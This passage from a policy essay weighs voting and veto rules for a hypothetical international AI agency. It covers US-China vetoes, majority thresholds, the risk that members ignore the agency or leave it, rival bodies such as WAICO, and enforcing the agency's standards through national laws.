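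The United States might prefer not to share decisions at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers several voting systems for a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies, but judges a project led by the American government more likely. The other participants would then be informed or consulted but have no explicit right to decide. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that agreement between the United States and China, the two likely veto holders, is becoming harder too.

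Under majority rule, measures can pass despite American objections. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, although the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft won 58 per cent of the votes cast for or against, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule. American negotiators could reasonably ask for a higher majority for standards as well as for classification.

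The best reply to a reluctant great power is that its rival would have a general veto too. If the United States could block every technical standard, China could also block the standards that the United States wants. A government that expects to win most technical votes therefore gains by confining both vetoes to sanctions and membership. The United States proposed giving up many of its Security Council vetoes in 1948, when it could usually find a majority there.

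Whether that argument persuades either government depends on who holds the other thirteen seats. Neither would want a board on which its rival could regularly win nine votes. The negotiators would probably have to agree on the board's composition and the veto together. A narrow veto would be easier to accept if the classification rule required ten votes and the treaty limited the range of thresholds.

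Even a government that joins may later ignore the agency or leave. By the UN speaker's figures, an agency without the United States would cover at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Without China it would still cover up to 85 per cent, but rules that bound American developers but not their Chinese competitors would be hard to defend in Washington.

Both governments have alternatives to the agency. China has the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hosts, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) reports that members need not subscribe to shared political values. The organization does not offer the invented agency's inspections or sanctions, and their absence may be part of its appeal to a government that has just lost a vote.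 The United States can rely on its own export controls and on arrangements with allies.

Other countries may also proceed without the United States. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by twenty other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The body could develop tests and publish findings without American consent, but it would need American cooperation to examine most of the largest computing clusters.

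A broader veto would not necessarily keep the great powers in the agency. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement despite having a permanent veto in the Security Council. Nationalist China and the Soviet Union stayed in the Council after its presidents disregarded their votes in 1950 and 1959, but those rulings imposed no obligation on them, so they are weak evidence of how a government would react to losing access to chips. An agency has a better chance of keeping an outvoted member if it responds to disagreement first with a test, a deadline or a reasoned ruling, and export restrictions come only later.

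Removing automatic penalties creates the opposite risk, that the agency's standards will have little effect. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* argues that recommendations and voluntary frameworks consistently fail to constrain motivated actors. The Syrian case supports this concern, because the majority could establish what Syria had done, but this did not make its government cooperate. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, Syria could have admitted to major lies and complied fully, but chose to continue the deception.

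Standards can have more effect where companies want access to a market. The AI Act gives companies a legal benefit for following harmonised standards, and the standards bodies do not have to vote on fines. Governments could likewise write an AI agency's standards into their own licensing, procurement or product-safety laws. The board would set the tests by majority vote, and each government would decide how to enforce them at home.

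National enforcement would still leave gaps. A country with few AI companies could adopt the strictest rules without changing much, while the United States or China could decline to enforce the same rules against its own leading developer. The agency could then show that the developer had failed the test, and other governments could restrict the developer's products, but neither the agency nor those governments could stop it from training its next model in its own country.
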